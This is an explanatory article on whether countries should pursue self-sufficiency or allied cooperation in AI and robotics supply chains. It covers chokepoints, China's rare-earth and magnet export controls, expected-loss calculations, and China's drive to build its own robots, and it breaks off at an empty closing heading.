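# Technological self-sufficiency versus allied cooperation in robotics and AI supply chains

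## What self-sufficiency and allied cooperation mean in AI and robotics

Technological self-sufficiency is a country's ability to make a technology and its critical inputs without foreign suppliers. Allied cooperation divides production and research among countries that agree to keep supplying one another. The choice between them matters in artificial intelligence and robotics because both industries depend on long supply chains in which a few firms in one or two countries do nearly all the work at several steps. These steps are called chokepoints because whoever controls one can halt production for everyone downstream. Governments can cut off supply at a chokepoint with export controls, which legally require a licence to supply certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. In 2023, China imposed export controls on two minor metals, gallium and germanium, in response to American controls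 on chips.

### From ore to AI model

The AI chain starts with minerals, and refining them matters more than mining them. China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 critical strategic materials, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a mid-2026 map of the chain by the American research firm Rhodium Group. Some of these markets are tiny but have far-reaching effects. China produces about 79% of germanium, a by-product of zinc used in the cores of the fibre-optic cables that data centres need in huge quantities.

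The positions reverse at the next step, the machines, materials and software for making chips. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands and their partners hold a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, on chip-design software and on inputs such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits onto silicon. Foreign toolmakers still have roughly three quarters of China's market for chipmaking machines.

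American companies, Nvidia above all, design the leading AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them. Chipmakers label manufacturing generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres is more than eleven times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, the main Chinese producers. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85% of that market, and the American firm Micron has the rest. China is much stronger in the older, cheaper chips that manage power and run motors, with 40% of world production in 2025, up from 32% in 2023.

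The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States held about 75% of the world's AI computing power in April 2025 and China 15%. China has the electricity to expand its share. Rhodium Group projects that by 2030 it could power more than twice as much data-centre capacity as the United States could. Less efficient chips reduce that advantage, since Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same work.

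AI models are the last stage of the supply chain. Since 2023, every model that has advanced the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, has come from the United States, with Chinese models three to fourteen months behind. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In 2025, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, compared with 31% for American models.

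Rhodium Group scores China against a bloc it calls the G7+: the G7, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. This slightly overstates the bloc's strength, because it treats these governments as one player even though Rhodium Group concedes that they do not share a stance on China. The bloc's "dominance" in chips therefore assumes cooperation that may not last.

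### From magnet to robot

Robots need many of the same chips, and they also need a body. The costly part of the body is the actuator, the motor, gears and electronics that move a joint. A humanoid robot, built roughly to the shape of a person, has dozens of them. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* breaks the world's production capacity for some actuator parts down by country:

| Part of the joint | China | Japan | Next named country | Everyone else |
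|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets in the motor | 90% | 3% | United States, 3% | 4% |
| Precision bearings | 40% | 25% | Germany, 20% | 15% |
| Position sensors | 40% | 30% | Germany, 15% | 15% |
| Driver boards and power electronics | 30% | 20% | South Korea, 15% | 35% |

Only the magnets are close to a monopoly. German and Japanese firms lead instead in gears and screws, which turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong, exact movement. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. Humanoid.guide (2026) gives Japan's Nabtesco 65% of the market for RV reducers, a type of heavy-duty gear. For harmonic drives, the thin flexible gears in smaller joints, it gives one Japanese firm 50% and China 42%. Humanoid.guide sells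 market reports, so its figures are rough.

China's strength comes mainly from the fact that the electric-car industry produces batteries and many motors. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* identifies touch and force sensors as parts with no large neighbouring industry to bring their cost down, and predicts shortages of them.

Chinese companies assemble most of the cheaper robots, while high-end assembly is split among several countries. China made about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, some 90% of the world total, and its factories installed more industrial robots over five years than those of all other countries combined. The Swiss-Swedish company ABB and Japan's FANUC still lead in high-end industrial machines. China gets most of its software for training and controlling robots from abroad, and MERICS finds that most major Chinese robot makers work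 with Nvidia's products in some way.

### Four policies

A government facing these chains has four broad options, which form a scale according to which foreign suppliers it is willing to rely on.

Full self-sufficiency means relying on no other country at any step of the supply chain. The state pays to build capacity that already exists elsewhere, then guarantees customers for the new producers. China has gone furthest, putting $47.5 billion into the latest round of its national chip fund. In telecoms, Beijing reportedly told operators to reserve at least 70% of their 4G equipment purchases for Huawei and ZTE, a quota that rose above 90% for 5G. Aridi and Kroll (2026) warn in *Building Bridges—Not Walls—for Technological Sovereignty* that if the state moves before its producers can compete, a few established firms capture the public money while consumers pay for it.

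Onshoring of selected steps means moving production of chosen goods into the home country and buying the rest abroad. India, for example, funds its own language models, data sets and public computing, but its AI industry runs on Nvidia and AMD chips and American cloud companies, according to country studies by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Choosing the steps is difficult because a domestic model that relies on imported chips still stops improving if the country can no longer import them.

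Under trusted-partner supply, a government accepts the risk of depending on an agreed group of countries and tries to keep everyone else out of the sensitive steps. The economic argument for this approach is scale. A new germanium refinery outside China cannot match Chinese prices with orders from only one country. A small production network already joins the United States, Canada and Belgium, and Rhodium Group thinks pooled purchase commitments and price floors could help it grow. Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains launched in December 2025, is an example of trusted-partner supply.

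Open trade means buying from whoever offers the best terms. It is the cheapest policy while supplies flow, and it is fairly safe for parts with many sellers, but it gives no protection at a chokepoint.

Few countries pick one option for a whole industry. China, for example, uses several for the parts of a single humanoid robot. It is close to self-sufficient in magnets and batteries. It is onshoring harmonic drives, which the Suzhou firm Green Harmonic now sells for 30% less than the established leaders, at a quality that investors at Andreessen Horowitz judge to be equal. It gets the finest ball screws through open trade with Germany and Japan, both American allies. It can buy the robot's onboard computer from an American company because US export controls have so far not focused on that type of chip.

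The United States has different strengths and gaps in making the same product. Tesla can use American chips and software for its Optimus humanoid, but Morgan Stanley estimated that replacing every Chinese component would raise the cost of the second-generation robot from $46,000 to $131,000. This estimate measures the cost of excluding one country, although it is often cited as the cost of self-reliance. It would apply equally to a robot that American, Japanese and German companies built together without Chinese parts.

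### Asymmetric interdependence

Countries that trade depend on each other, but rarely equally, so a break would usually hurt one more than the other. This is called asymmetric interdependence. The idea goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 book on trade and national power. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye built on it in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), arguing that the less dependent side can use its position as political leverage. In *Joseph S. Nye Jr*, an obituary for his co-author, Keohane (2025) judges the United States less dependent than its partner in all of its major trading relationships, which makes American threats effective for a time. He argues that in the long run those threats drive large states to become more self-reliant, and that the less a state can count on its partner, the more it will spend on self-reliance.

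Keohane is describing trade as a whole. The picture is less favourable to the United States at individual stages of the supply chain, because which country depends more on the other varies by stage. China would suffer more from an interruption in supplies of high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking machines, and the United States from one in magnets. The value of the trade is also a poor guide to the harm an interruption would cause. Countries spend very little on germanium imports, but a shortage could delay data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

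### Sovereignty as a matter of degree

"Sovereign AI" refers to a state's control over the AI it relies on, which may cover data, computers, models, or only the terms of use. Politicians often speak of it as something a country has or lacks, while researchers mostly treat it as a matter of degree. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) defines it as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI and concludes that almost no country can control every layer. CSET calls the usual condition "partial sovereignty".

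Part of the reason is that there are several kinds of control, and a country can have one without the others. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the practical ability to keep the computers, networks and power running). A government may own a data centre, for example, but be unable to replace a failed chip in it.

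Sources disagree about whether the United States and China could be self-sufficient in AI. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), holds that no other state could realistically secure every layer of the supply chain, however much it spent. Rhodium Group thinks only China has a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency. The chief data scientist of the Centre for European Policy Studies, replying to Aridi and Kroll in *Smart Strategies for Tech Sovereignty* in Issues in Science and Technology, says neither country fully controls AI or chips from end to end. The last two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Rhodium Group is assessing what China could achieve and the reply describes the current situation. The reply is right about the present, since China still lacks proven high-bandwidth memory of its own and the United States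 lacks magnets.

How a writer defines sovereignty also shapes their conclusions. Aridi and Kroll define technological sovereignty as having enough domestic capability or reliable foreign partners to avoid depending on one or very few suppliers. Under this definition, allied supply can make a country sovereign if the allies are reliable. Someone who thinks no partner is reliable in a crisis would use the same definition to argue for self-sufficiency.

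Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put the trade-off into a formal model. A government divides a budget among four things (data, computing, models, and the fit with local languages and values), which add up to a sovereignty score *S*. It also chooses its openness *O*, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full involvement in international networks. Its aim is to maximise

*W* = α*S* + (1 − α) · *g* ln(1 + *kO*) − λ*pO*

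Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, *g* and *k* set how large the benefits of openness are and how quickly they level off, *p* is the exposure that each unit of openness brings, and λ is how much the government minds exposure. At the best level of openness, a little more would add as much benefit as risk. This gives *O* = (1 − α)*g*/(λ*p*) − 1/*k*, within the limits of 0 and 1. Isolation is the best policy only if (1 − α)*gk* is no greater than λ*p*, meaning that even the first small step towards openness adds at least as much risk as benefit.

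The model helps clarify the argument but does not settle it. It assumes benefits that level off and a cost that rises linearly, which produces a middling answer for a wide range of values, so the conclusion in favour of "managed interdependence" comes partly from the shape of the curves. The model also uses a single number for exposure, although actual exposure is very different for magnets than for bearings. It does seem right to treat spending at home and openness abroad as separate choices, so that a country can raise both.

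### Two claims to test

Critics of self-reliance argue that it fragments supply chains, splitting one world market into separate ones with their own suppliers, rules and standards. Tanner and colleagues forecast that sovereign AI systems "could fragment markets", and Rhodium Group forecasts that badly coordinated national plans could splinter demand and duplicate infrastructure.

Evidence that self-reliance splits markets would be a fall in trade between blocs after a country adopts such a policy, a lasting price gap for the same part in two markets, or standards that stop a machine approved in one market from working in the other. Evidence against it would be a new domestic producer that sells abroad and so gives everyone another supplier, or goods that keep flowing through third countries. The order of events also matters. American restrictions on selling chipmaking tools to China were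 already in force by mid-2024. Over the next seven quarters, sales in China by the five leading foreign makers of these tools shrank at an average annual rate of 3%, while those of the top five Chinese makers grew at 36%. This suggests that the market is splitting, but with the cut-off coming before the self-reliance, as Keohane's account would lead one to expect.

The other claim is that self-reliance slows safety research, the work of finding, measuring and reducing the ways AI systems and robots can cause harm. This could happen if researchers lose access to foreign models and machines, governments stop sharing test results, or money goes into duplicating capabilities. Signs would be lapsed joint tests, fewer safety papers with authors from both sides of a divide, or safety budgets that shrink as national programmes grow. The claim would be weaker if national programmes paid for safety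 teams that would not otherwise exist, or if countries seeking independence published models that gave outside researchers more to inspect.

MERICS reports that in China's work on AI-driven robots "capability development is vastly outpacing safety research". A team from Shanghai AI Lab, East China Normal University and Tsinghua University set out to narrow that gap with a research roadmap in September 2025. Showing that self-reliance caused the gap would require the same comparison for a country that buys its robot parts freely. China is also a poor test case because the companies in question still build on Nvidia's chips and software, so the gap opened within a supply chain that remains partly international.

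## How dependence on a foreign supplier becomes a means of pressure

The best argument for self-reliance is that a government that controls a chokepoint chooses when to use it, and the dependent country cannot build a refinery or a magnet plant within weeks. Private firms rarely build such plants in advance, because each saves money by buying from the cheapest supplier and none bears the loss to the whole economy. The foreign government may win lower tariffs or a looser rule without stopping a shipment, if the buyer expects a cut-off to do serious harm. Trade statistics do not record such concessions. Stocks and allied suppliers soften a cut-off, while domestic production that starts from the raw materials removes the foreign government's power to cause one.

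### Cutting off and monitoring

*Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), explains how this power can arise without anyone planning it. Keohane and Nye's account of asymmetric interdependence mostly compares pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman look at networks. Each firm wants the cheapest and most convenient connection, usually the one most other firms already use, so business gathers at a few hubs. A firm that then leaves on its own pays more and gains little. A government with legal authority over a hub can therefore put pressure even on countries with which it has little direct trade.

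A state that controls a hub in a network can put pressure on others by shutting them out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also read the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange international transfers. Together with its allies, the United States could both demand records from SWIFT and exclude countries from it. On the internet, the United States could only collect information, because American law obliged companies to hand over data but no American agency had the power to make them cut off a foreign country. To weaponize a hub, a state therefore needs a suitable law and an agency to enforce it, as well as control of the hub.

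China now has this kind of leverage over rare earths, a group of metals used in the strongest permanent magnets. Its commerce ministry decides on export licences, and the procedure lets it both cut off supplies and monitor buyers. The Chinese exporter files the application but relies on its European customer for details of who will use the goods and for what, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In Datamar News' *China Demands Sensitive Information in Exchange for Rare Earth Exports, Companies Warn*, a manager at the Italian loudspeaker maker B&C Speakers says the company sent photographs and a video of its production line, customers' names and some purchase orders because officials otherwise set the papers aside. With enough of these files, the ministry would know which foreign factories use which magnets and could work out which of them have no other supplier.

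### Why market share misleads

When a foreign supplier cuts off a good, the damage depends on how long buyers need to get it elsewhere. Debates about dependence often consider only market share, such as China's roughly 90% of permanent magnets, which measures where a good comes from. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, treats concentration as only one part of exposure, alongside substitutes, the cost of switching and the time needed to replace a supplier. Switching time differs sharply between two of its cases. Amazon and Microsoft dominate cloud computing in Britain, where fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. A few firms also dominate frontier AI models, but a company in Singapore can often change models with little trouble because it can reach many of them through the same connecting software.

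An ordinary part can become a chokepoint when a buyer has approved only one supplier for it. Many companies make batteries, but the American drone maker Skydio had approved only a Chinese subsidiary of Japan's TDK. When China cut off the supply, Skydio rationed its remaining batteries and expected to need up to six months to qualify a replacement, according to the consultancy Sinolytics. This dependence would not have been visible in the subsidiary's world market share. Japanese ownership did not protect Skydio either, because the factory was subject to Chinese law. Makers of robot joints face a similar delay if a new magnet forces them to redesign and retest a motor.

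How soon a shortage hurts depends on how much buyers have in stock. In the first nine months of 2026, Chinese shipments of yttrium oxide to Japan fell to about 18 tonnes, from 888 a year earlier, according to *Çin kritik metal sevkiyatını kıstı* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. Yttrium is used in heat-resistant coatings for jet engines and in chipmaking equipment. Japanese firms kept going by drawing down stocks and using less, and in the autumn they expected serious trouble only towards the end of the year. Carmakers short of magnets in 2025 had no such stocks and cut output within months.

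### What a cut-off would cost on average

A rough formula puts these things together:

expected yearly loss = chance of a cut-off per year × loss per month × months needed to replace the supplier

Suppose a country's factories buy one kind of magnet from a single foreign supplier. Each year, there is a 5% chance that the supplier's government will cut off sales. The factories would lose $2 billion for each month without magnets, and finding a replacement would take 18 months. The expected loss is 0.05 × $2 billion × 18, or $1.8 billion a year. On average, the country would save money by spending any smaller amount each year to remove the risk entirely.

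A stock that covers six months of normal use shortens the gap to 12 months. It is worth having if storing it and tying up the money cost less than the $600 million a year it saves. The country could instead approve a second supplier, in an allied country, that would need six months to expand its output. The table leaves out anything the ally delivers during those six months.

| Preparation | Months without magnets | Expected loss per year |
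|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | $1.8 billion |
| Six-month stock | 12 | $1.2 billion |
| Approved allied supplier | 6 | $0.6 billion |
| Both | 0 | none |

On these figures, a domestic magnet industry is hard to justify, because a stockpile and an allied supplier provide the same protection. An advocate of self-reliance can reply that the average loss is much smaller than the loss from a single cut-off. An unprepared country would lose $36 billion in the one year in twenty when the cut-off came, and a government may sensibly pay more than the average loss to avoid that. The 5% probability is also a guess. Japan has suffered at least two disruptions of its Chinese rare-earth supply since 2010, or about one every eight years, and at that rate the unprepared country's expected loss would be $4.5 billion a year. The probability also depends on the size of the loss, because the more a cut-off would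 hurt, the more useful it is as a threat. Finally, the formula leaves out any concessions the buyer makes to keep supplies coming.

### China's rare-earth and magnet controls since 2025

China's controls have mostly delayed and rationed exports, which the formula does not capture well. On 4 April 2025, apparently in reaction to American tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and of magnets containing terbium or dysprosium, which help a magnet keep its strength when a motor runs hot. The requirement covered exports to every country, as the EU's chamber of commerce in China stressed in its *Statement on China's Export Controls on Rare Earth Elements* (2025).

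China's rare earth magnet exports fell sharply in April and May, and the shortages forced carmakers to cut production. Exports recovered to 6,146 tonnes in August after trade deals with the European Union and the United States, according to The Telegraph India's *China's rare earth magnet exports dip 6.1% in September* (2025). Individual firms still had a lot of trouble. Table.Media's *Survey* (2025) reported that by September, Chinese authorities had approved only 19 of the 141 licence applications from firms in a chamber survey. In a later survey, 40% of firms told the chamber that approval took longer than the official 45 days, according to Porylo's *China Export Controls Concerning*. One respondent estimated its extra costs at more than €250 million.

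In December 2025, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2025), said it had approved a number of general licences, which spare an exporter from applying for each shipment. But the European Chamber (2026) found in April that licensing could take several months and had improved only marginally.

China's rules of 9 October 2025 added five more rare earths and rare-earth processing equipment to its export controls. They also claimed authority over certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) notes that this claim resembles the American rules on foreign-made goods. A ministry spokesman said the measures were partly a response to an American rule of 29 September, which extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

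Three weeks later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. China suspended the October rules, and the United States reportedly agreed to delay its rule on subsidiaries, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). This is good evidence for advocates of self-reliance, because a threat that China had barely begun to carry out helped change American export policy.

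China suspended the October rules for one year, then on 9 November 2026 extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The trade truce between China and the United States expires on the same day. A separate December 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The licensing requirements of April 2025 remain in force.

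In 2026 the effects came to depend on the customer's nationality. China's total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of the year (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, 2026). Exports to the United States averaged 479 tonnes a month over the same period, down from 586 tonnes in 2022 to 2024 (The Business Times, *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce*, 2026). These figures exclude magnets inside finished motors and machines, so American industry may be receiving more than they show. In January, during a dispute over Taiwan, China also restricted exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Magnet shipments to Japan were 52.2% lower in July than a year earlier, and 17.1% lower in August (China Economic Review, *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue*, 2026).

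### Which robot makers felt it

Elon Musk said in autumn 2026 that the magnet curbs had delayed Tesla's Optimus humanoid by two to three months: "We had robots with no arms." The arm's actuators need very small motors, so weaker magnets are a poor substitute. The estimate is Musk's own, and he described the robot's hands as the harder problem. He concluded that Tesla has to make all the parts domestically, but Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder* (2026) also mentions that Tesla is certifying partners in China to supply Optimus parts.

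China has also restricted sales to specific companies. In June 2026 it put ten American firms on its export control list, which bars Chinese suppliers from selling them dual-use goods. Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names Jaia Robotics, Teal Drones and the motor maker Aveox among them. China added fourteen European entities in July.

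China has since extended export licensing from magnets to robots. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need licences for certain legged robots, including four-legged models that can run at 20 kilometres an hour or more, and for their most powerful joints. The controls also cover software such as robot operating systems and training platforms, and know-how for dexterous hands, according to *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The ministry says it will approve applications that meet the requirements. Chinese firms shipped 97% of the world's humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, which gives China considerable leverage, but its robot makers are exposed too. Unitree, a leading Chinese robot maker, earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad, and its shares fell 8% after the announcement, according to The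 Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

### Objections to the case for self-reliance

Pressuring customers drives them away, as Keohane argues about American threats. Farrell and Newman give the example of China, which began to rethink its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut off the telecoms firm ZTE. Buyers of Chinese magnets now have the same reason to look elsewhere. TSMC has begun asking its equipment suppliers for motors without rare earths, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets* (2026). Such motors exist, but they are larger, less efficient or less precise. About a third of the European firms in the chamber's December 2025 survey planned to move their sourcing out of China, according to Bloomberg's *Europeans Tally Huge Costs of China’s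 Controls on Critical Goods* (2025).

The prospect that buyers will switch suppliers weakens the case for heavy government spending on home production, but switching can take many years. Japan has been trying to rely less on China since 2010, when a maritime dispute between the two countries brought a sharp drop in rare-earth shipments. It backed the Australian producer Lynas, recycled more and redesigned products to use less, as News On Japan's *China's Rare Earth Exports to Japan Fall* (2026) recounts. Sixteen years later, Japan has covered about half of its overall needs, but China still meets more than 80% of its demand for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, according to a Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). The analyst has an incentive to stress Japan's dependence, but the fall in Japan's dysprosium imports, to 13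 tonnes in half a year, suggests that the analyst is broadly right.

Brussels Signal's *China clamps down on exports of non restricted materials analysts warn* (2025) reports that some European companies are shifting production into China to avoid blocked shipments. Meanwhile, China earned 46.4% more from exports of rare-earth ores, metals and compounds in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier while shipping 8.7% less, according to The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). High prices should eventually pay for new refineries elsewhere, but a supplier that expects its leverage to shrink over a decade may decide to use it sooner.

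Home production also has single points of failure. The United States has one active rare-earth mine, and China added its operator, MP Materials, to its export control list in June 2026 along with nine other firms, according to Daily Sabah's *China adds US rare earth, other firms to its export controls list* (2026). The company at the centre of America's effort to escape Chinese controls is therefore cut off from Chinese dual-use goods. Domestically owned firms can also fail. Sim and colleagues cite UKCloud, a British-owned provider that collapsed. Suppose the invented country builds one magnet plant at home, and there is a 2% chance each year that a fire or a bankruptcy stops it for 18 months. The expected loss is $0.72 billion a year, which is more than the loss with an approved allied supplier.

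That comparison assumes that the ally can still deliver when the country needs it, but Japan's yttrium shortage suggests that it may be unable to. American aerospace, defence and technology firms buy parts and equipment from Japanese manufacturers, so Chinese restrictions on Japan can affect them even when their own shipments arrive. Tokyo has asked Washington to help restore shipments of the metal. An ally that buys its raw materials from the same country is only partly independent as a second supplier. If there is a one-in-three chance that the same event stops the allied producer too, the expected loss with an ally rises from $0.6 billion to $1 billion a year, and the loss with both an ally and a stock rises from nothing to $0.4 billion. Knowing where the ally's own inputs come from matters more here than adding a third source.

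Allies may also choose to stop supplying, as when foreign customers lost access to American AI models in June 2026. A careful buyer would include this in the formula as a separate probability of a cut-off, even for its closest partner.

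## China's drive to make its own robots

Ten years ago, imports met nearly three quarters of China's demand for industrial robots, and its leaders saw this as an economic weakness, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. China has been trying to replace those imports ever since, and no other country offers as full a test of self-reliance in robotics.

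### Plans, money and customers

In 2015 Beijing published Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy with robotics among its ten priority industries. A 2021 plan for the robot industry funded research to replace foreign suppliers of critical parts, and the 2023 "Robot+" plan created demand by telling ten sectors, including farming, logistics and health care, to adopt Chinese robots, according to Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026). Beijing dropped the "Made in China 2025" slogan after friction with foreign governments but kept its aims for robots.

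The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, steers AI research towards physical uses, above all robots, and thousands of regional and industry plans have to follow it. Humanoids are due to reach the market only towards the end of that period, according to *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. In 2026, to move humanoids out of the laboratory, the industry ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned companies set a target of more than a hundred valuable uses, and enough capacity to deploy about 10,000 machines, by the end of the year, as Huanqiu's *开启中国机器人的“作业模式* (2026) reports.

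Subsidies go to both makers and buyers. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite a Reuters estimate that the robot industry received more than $20 billion in grants, loans, tax credits and state-backed investment in late 2024 and early 2025. A new national fund aims to put $137 billion into AI and robotics start-ups over 20 years. Much of the money comes from provinces and cities, some of which pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects, according to MERICS. In 2014, Guangzhou began to pay 20% of the price of robots bought from the city's manufacturers. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, bought $17 million worth of humanoids in 2025 from several firms, including Unitree, in which it holds shares.

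These subsidies make the sales figures less reliable. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that Chinese firms have reason to exaggerate their robot purchases to claim support, and that start-ups have reason to inflate their orders.

The size of China's home market is harder to copy than its subsidies. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025. The next largest markets were the United States, with about 38,500, and Japan, with 36,200, while Germany installed fewer than 25,000, according to Exame's *China lidera instalação de robôs industriais com 354 mil novas unidades* (2026). A Chinese gear maker can therefore spread the cost of its tools and testing over far more units than a German one that sells only at home. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

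Grant-Chapman and colleagues point out that many of the supply chains Chinese robot makers now use began with foreign-owned robot companies manufacturing in China. Chinese firms also acquired technology by buying several leading German robot companies, including KUKA, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Foreign toolmakers are still opening plants in China, such as the machine-tool plant that Germany's Liebherr opened in Chongqing in 2025.

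The electric car industry brought in another group of suppliers. More than ten Chinese carmakers have moved into humanoids, and a Chery executive told Global Times (2026) that about 70% of a carmaker's capabilities carry over to robots. EYOU, a Shanghai firm that makes complete robot joints, sold 95,000 in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026. The robot industry had no quality standards of its own, so EYOU adopted the car industry's. One of its suppliers, which forges car parts, now makes robot housings to the same specifications. These claims come from companies promoting their products at a trade fair, but the pattern fits what MERICS found.

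### Chinese makers' share of the market

Chinese brands supplied 30% of the industrial robots installed in China in 2020 and 57% in 2024, the first year in which they outsold foreign brands. In 2025 their share slipped to 55%. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) puts China at 59% of world installations that year. Chinese suppliers sold 15% more robots in China than in 2024, while foreign suppliers sold 27% more.

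*我国高档数控机床与机器人产业十年发展回顾及展望* (陈, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year review funded by the Chinese Academy of Engineering, uses a Chinese industry count that puts domestic brands' share at 58.5% in 2024, close to the federation's figure, and implies a share of about 32% in 2015. If the two counts are also comparable in earlier years, the domestic share did not rise in the first five years of Made in China 2025, then nearly doubled in the next four. During those four years, Chinese robot makers were selling to new battery and solar-panel factories, which had no long-standing foreign suppliers to displace.

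Chinese robot brands are weakest in the industries where foreign firms have been selling longest. According to the International Federation of Robotics (2025), they had 31% of sales to the car industry in 2024, up nine percentage points from a year earlier, and 59% of sales to electronics factories. They had 80% in food and drink and the whole market in textiles.

This pattern explains part of the 2025 dip. *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026) reports that car factories in China installed 38% more robots than in 2024, while installations fell by 37% in food and drink and by 92% in textiles. Demand moved towards the industry that prefers foreign robots. But if Chinese makers had kept their 2024 share of each industry, they would still have ended 2025 with 56% or 57% of the market. The change in customers accounts for less than half of the fall, so Chinese makers also lost ground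 within some industries. One year is too short to establish a trend, but it shows that foreign suppliers can still compete in China after a decade of policy meant to replace them.

Exports are a better test than domestic sales of how competitive Chinese robots are, because foreign customers do not receive China's subsidies for buyers. China's share of world exports of industrial robots rose from 5.9% in 2020 to 16.7% in 2024. By value, China still imported more robots than it exported in 2024, but the gap had narrowed by 64% since 2015, to less than $400 million.

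### What Chinese robot makers still buy abroad

At China's leading robot companies, more than 80% of core parts are now Chinese, according to the industry association that 陈 and colleagues cite. The average hides large differences. PwC's *2026年智能机器人产业发展白皮书* (2026), a survey of the Chinese industry, and the academy's review together give a picture part by part:

| Part | What Chinese firms supply | What still comes mostly from abroad |
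|---|---|---|
| Harmonic drive gears | More than 75% of the home market | The remainder |
| RV reducer gears | Models for light to heavy loads | Most of those for heavy loads, mainly from Japan's Nabtesco |
| Planetary roller screws | A limited range of sizes, with uneven quality | Japanese and European firms have about 70% of the world market |
| Servo motors (precisely controlled motors) | Low-end and mid-range models | High-end models |
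| Coreless motors (very small, light motors) | Models with less torque and shorter lives | High-end models, from Germany's Faulhaber and Switzerland's Maxon |
| Sensors | Laser rangefinders at 30–50% below foreign prices, and force sensors in commercial volumes | Some high-end sensors |
| Controllers | Most mainstream demand | Part of the high-end market |
| AI chips | Few high-end chips for robots | Onboard computers, mainly from Nvidia |

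China's reliance on foreign parts may be falling fastest in sensors. Cheung (2025), an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, told a US congressional commission in February 2025 that China still relied on foreign torque sensors, which measure twisting force in a joint. By July 2026, PwC listed the Chinese firm Keli among companies selling six-axis force sensors in commercial volumes. The two accounts may describe different grades of sensor, so they are weaker evidence of progress than the figure for harmonic drives.

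Beijing's plans covered both types of gear, but Chinese firms have had more success with harmonic drives than with heavy RV reducers. Harmonic drives go into small arms and humanoid joints, which Chinese firms make in large numbers. The price of a Chinese harmonic drive has fallen to less than a third of the price of an imported one, and some foreign robot brands now buy them. RV reducers go into the large arms that lift and weld car bodies. Chinese versions exist, but their quality varies more from unit to unit, and most robot makers still choose Nabtesco. 陈 and colleagues describe a similar problem with complete robots for car plants. Chinese models have not had long enough trials on real production lines, and buyers distrust them, so the models improve slowly. Subsidies cannot easily supply years of reliable operation in customers' factories.

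Chinese firms are further behind in software than in hardware, but some of the foreign software they rely on is open-source. China could keep using that code if access were cut off, because it already has copies. It would be more vulnerable to losing Nvidia's simulators and chips, which have to work together.

The 80% figure also leaves out the machines that make the parts. EYOU's brand director says robot joints from the Yangtze delta can be made entirely from Chinese parts, including the magnets. But China Brief's *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* reports that Chinese robot firms complain of relying on foreign machine tools. The academy's review puts foreign dependence in the machine-tool industry at 21.1% in 2024, down from 35.7% in 2012. A joint with no foreign parts may still be made with a foreign grinding machine. Losing access to new foreign machines would not stop production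 at once, but would make it harder to expand or to improve precision.

### Did self-reliance work?

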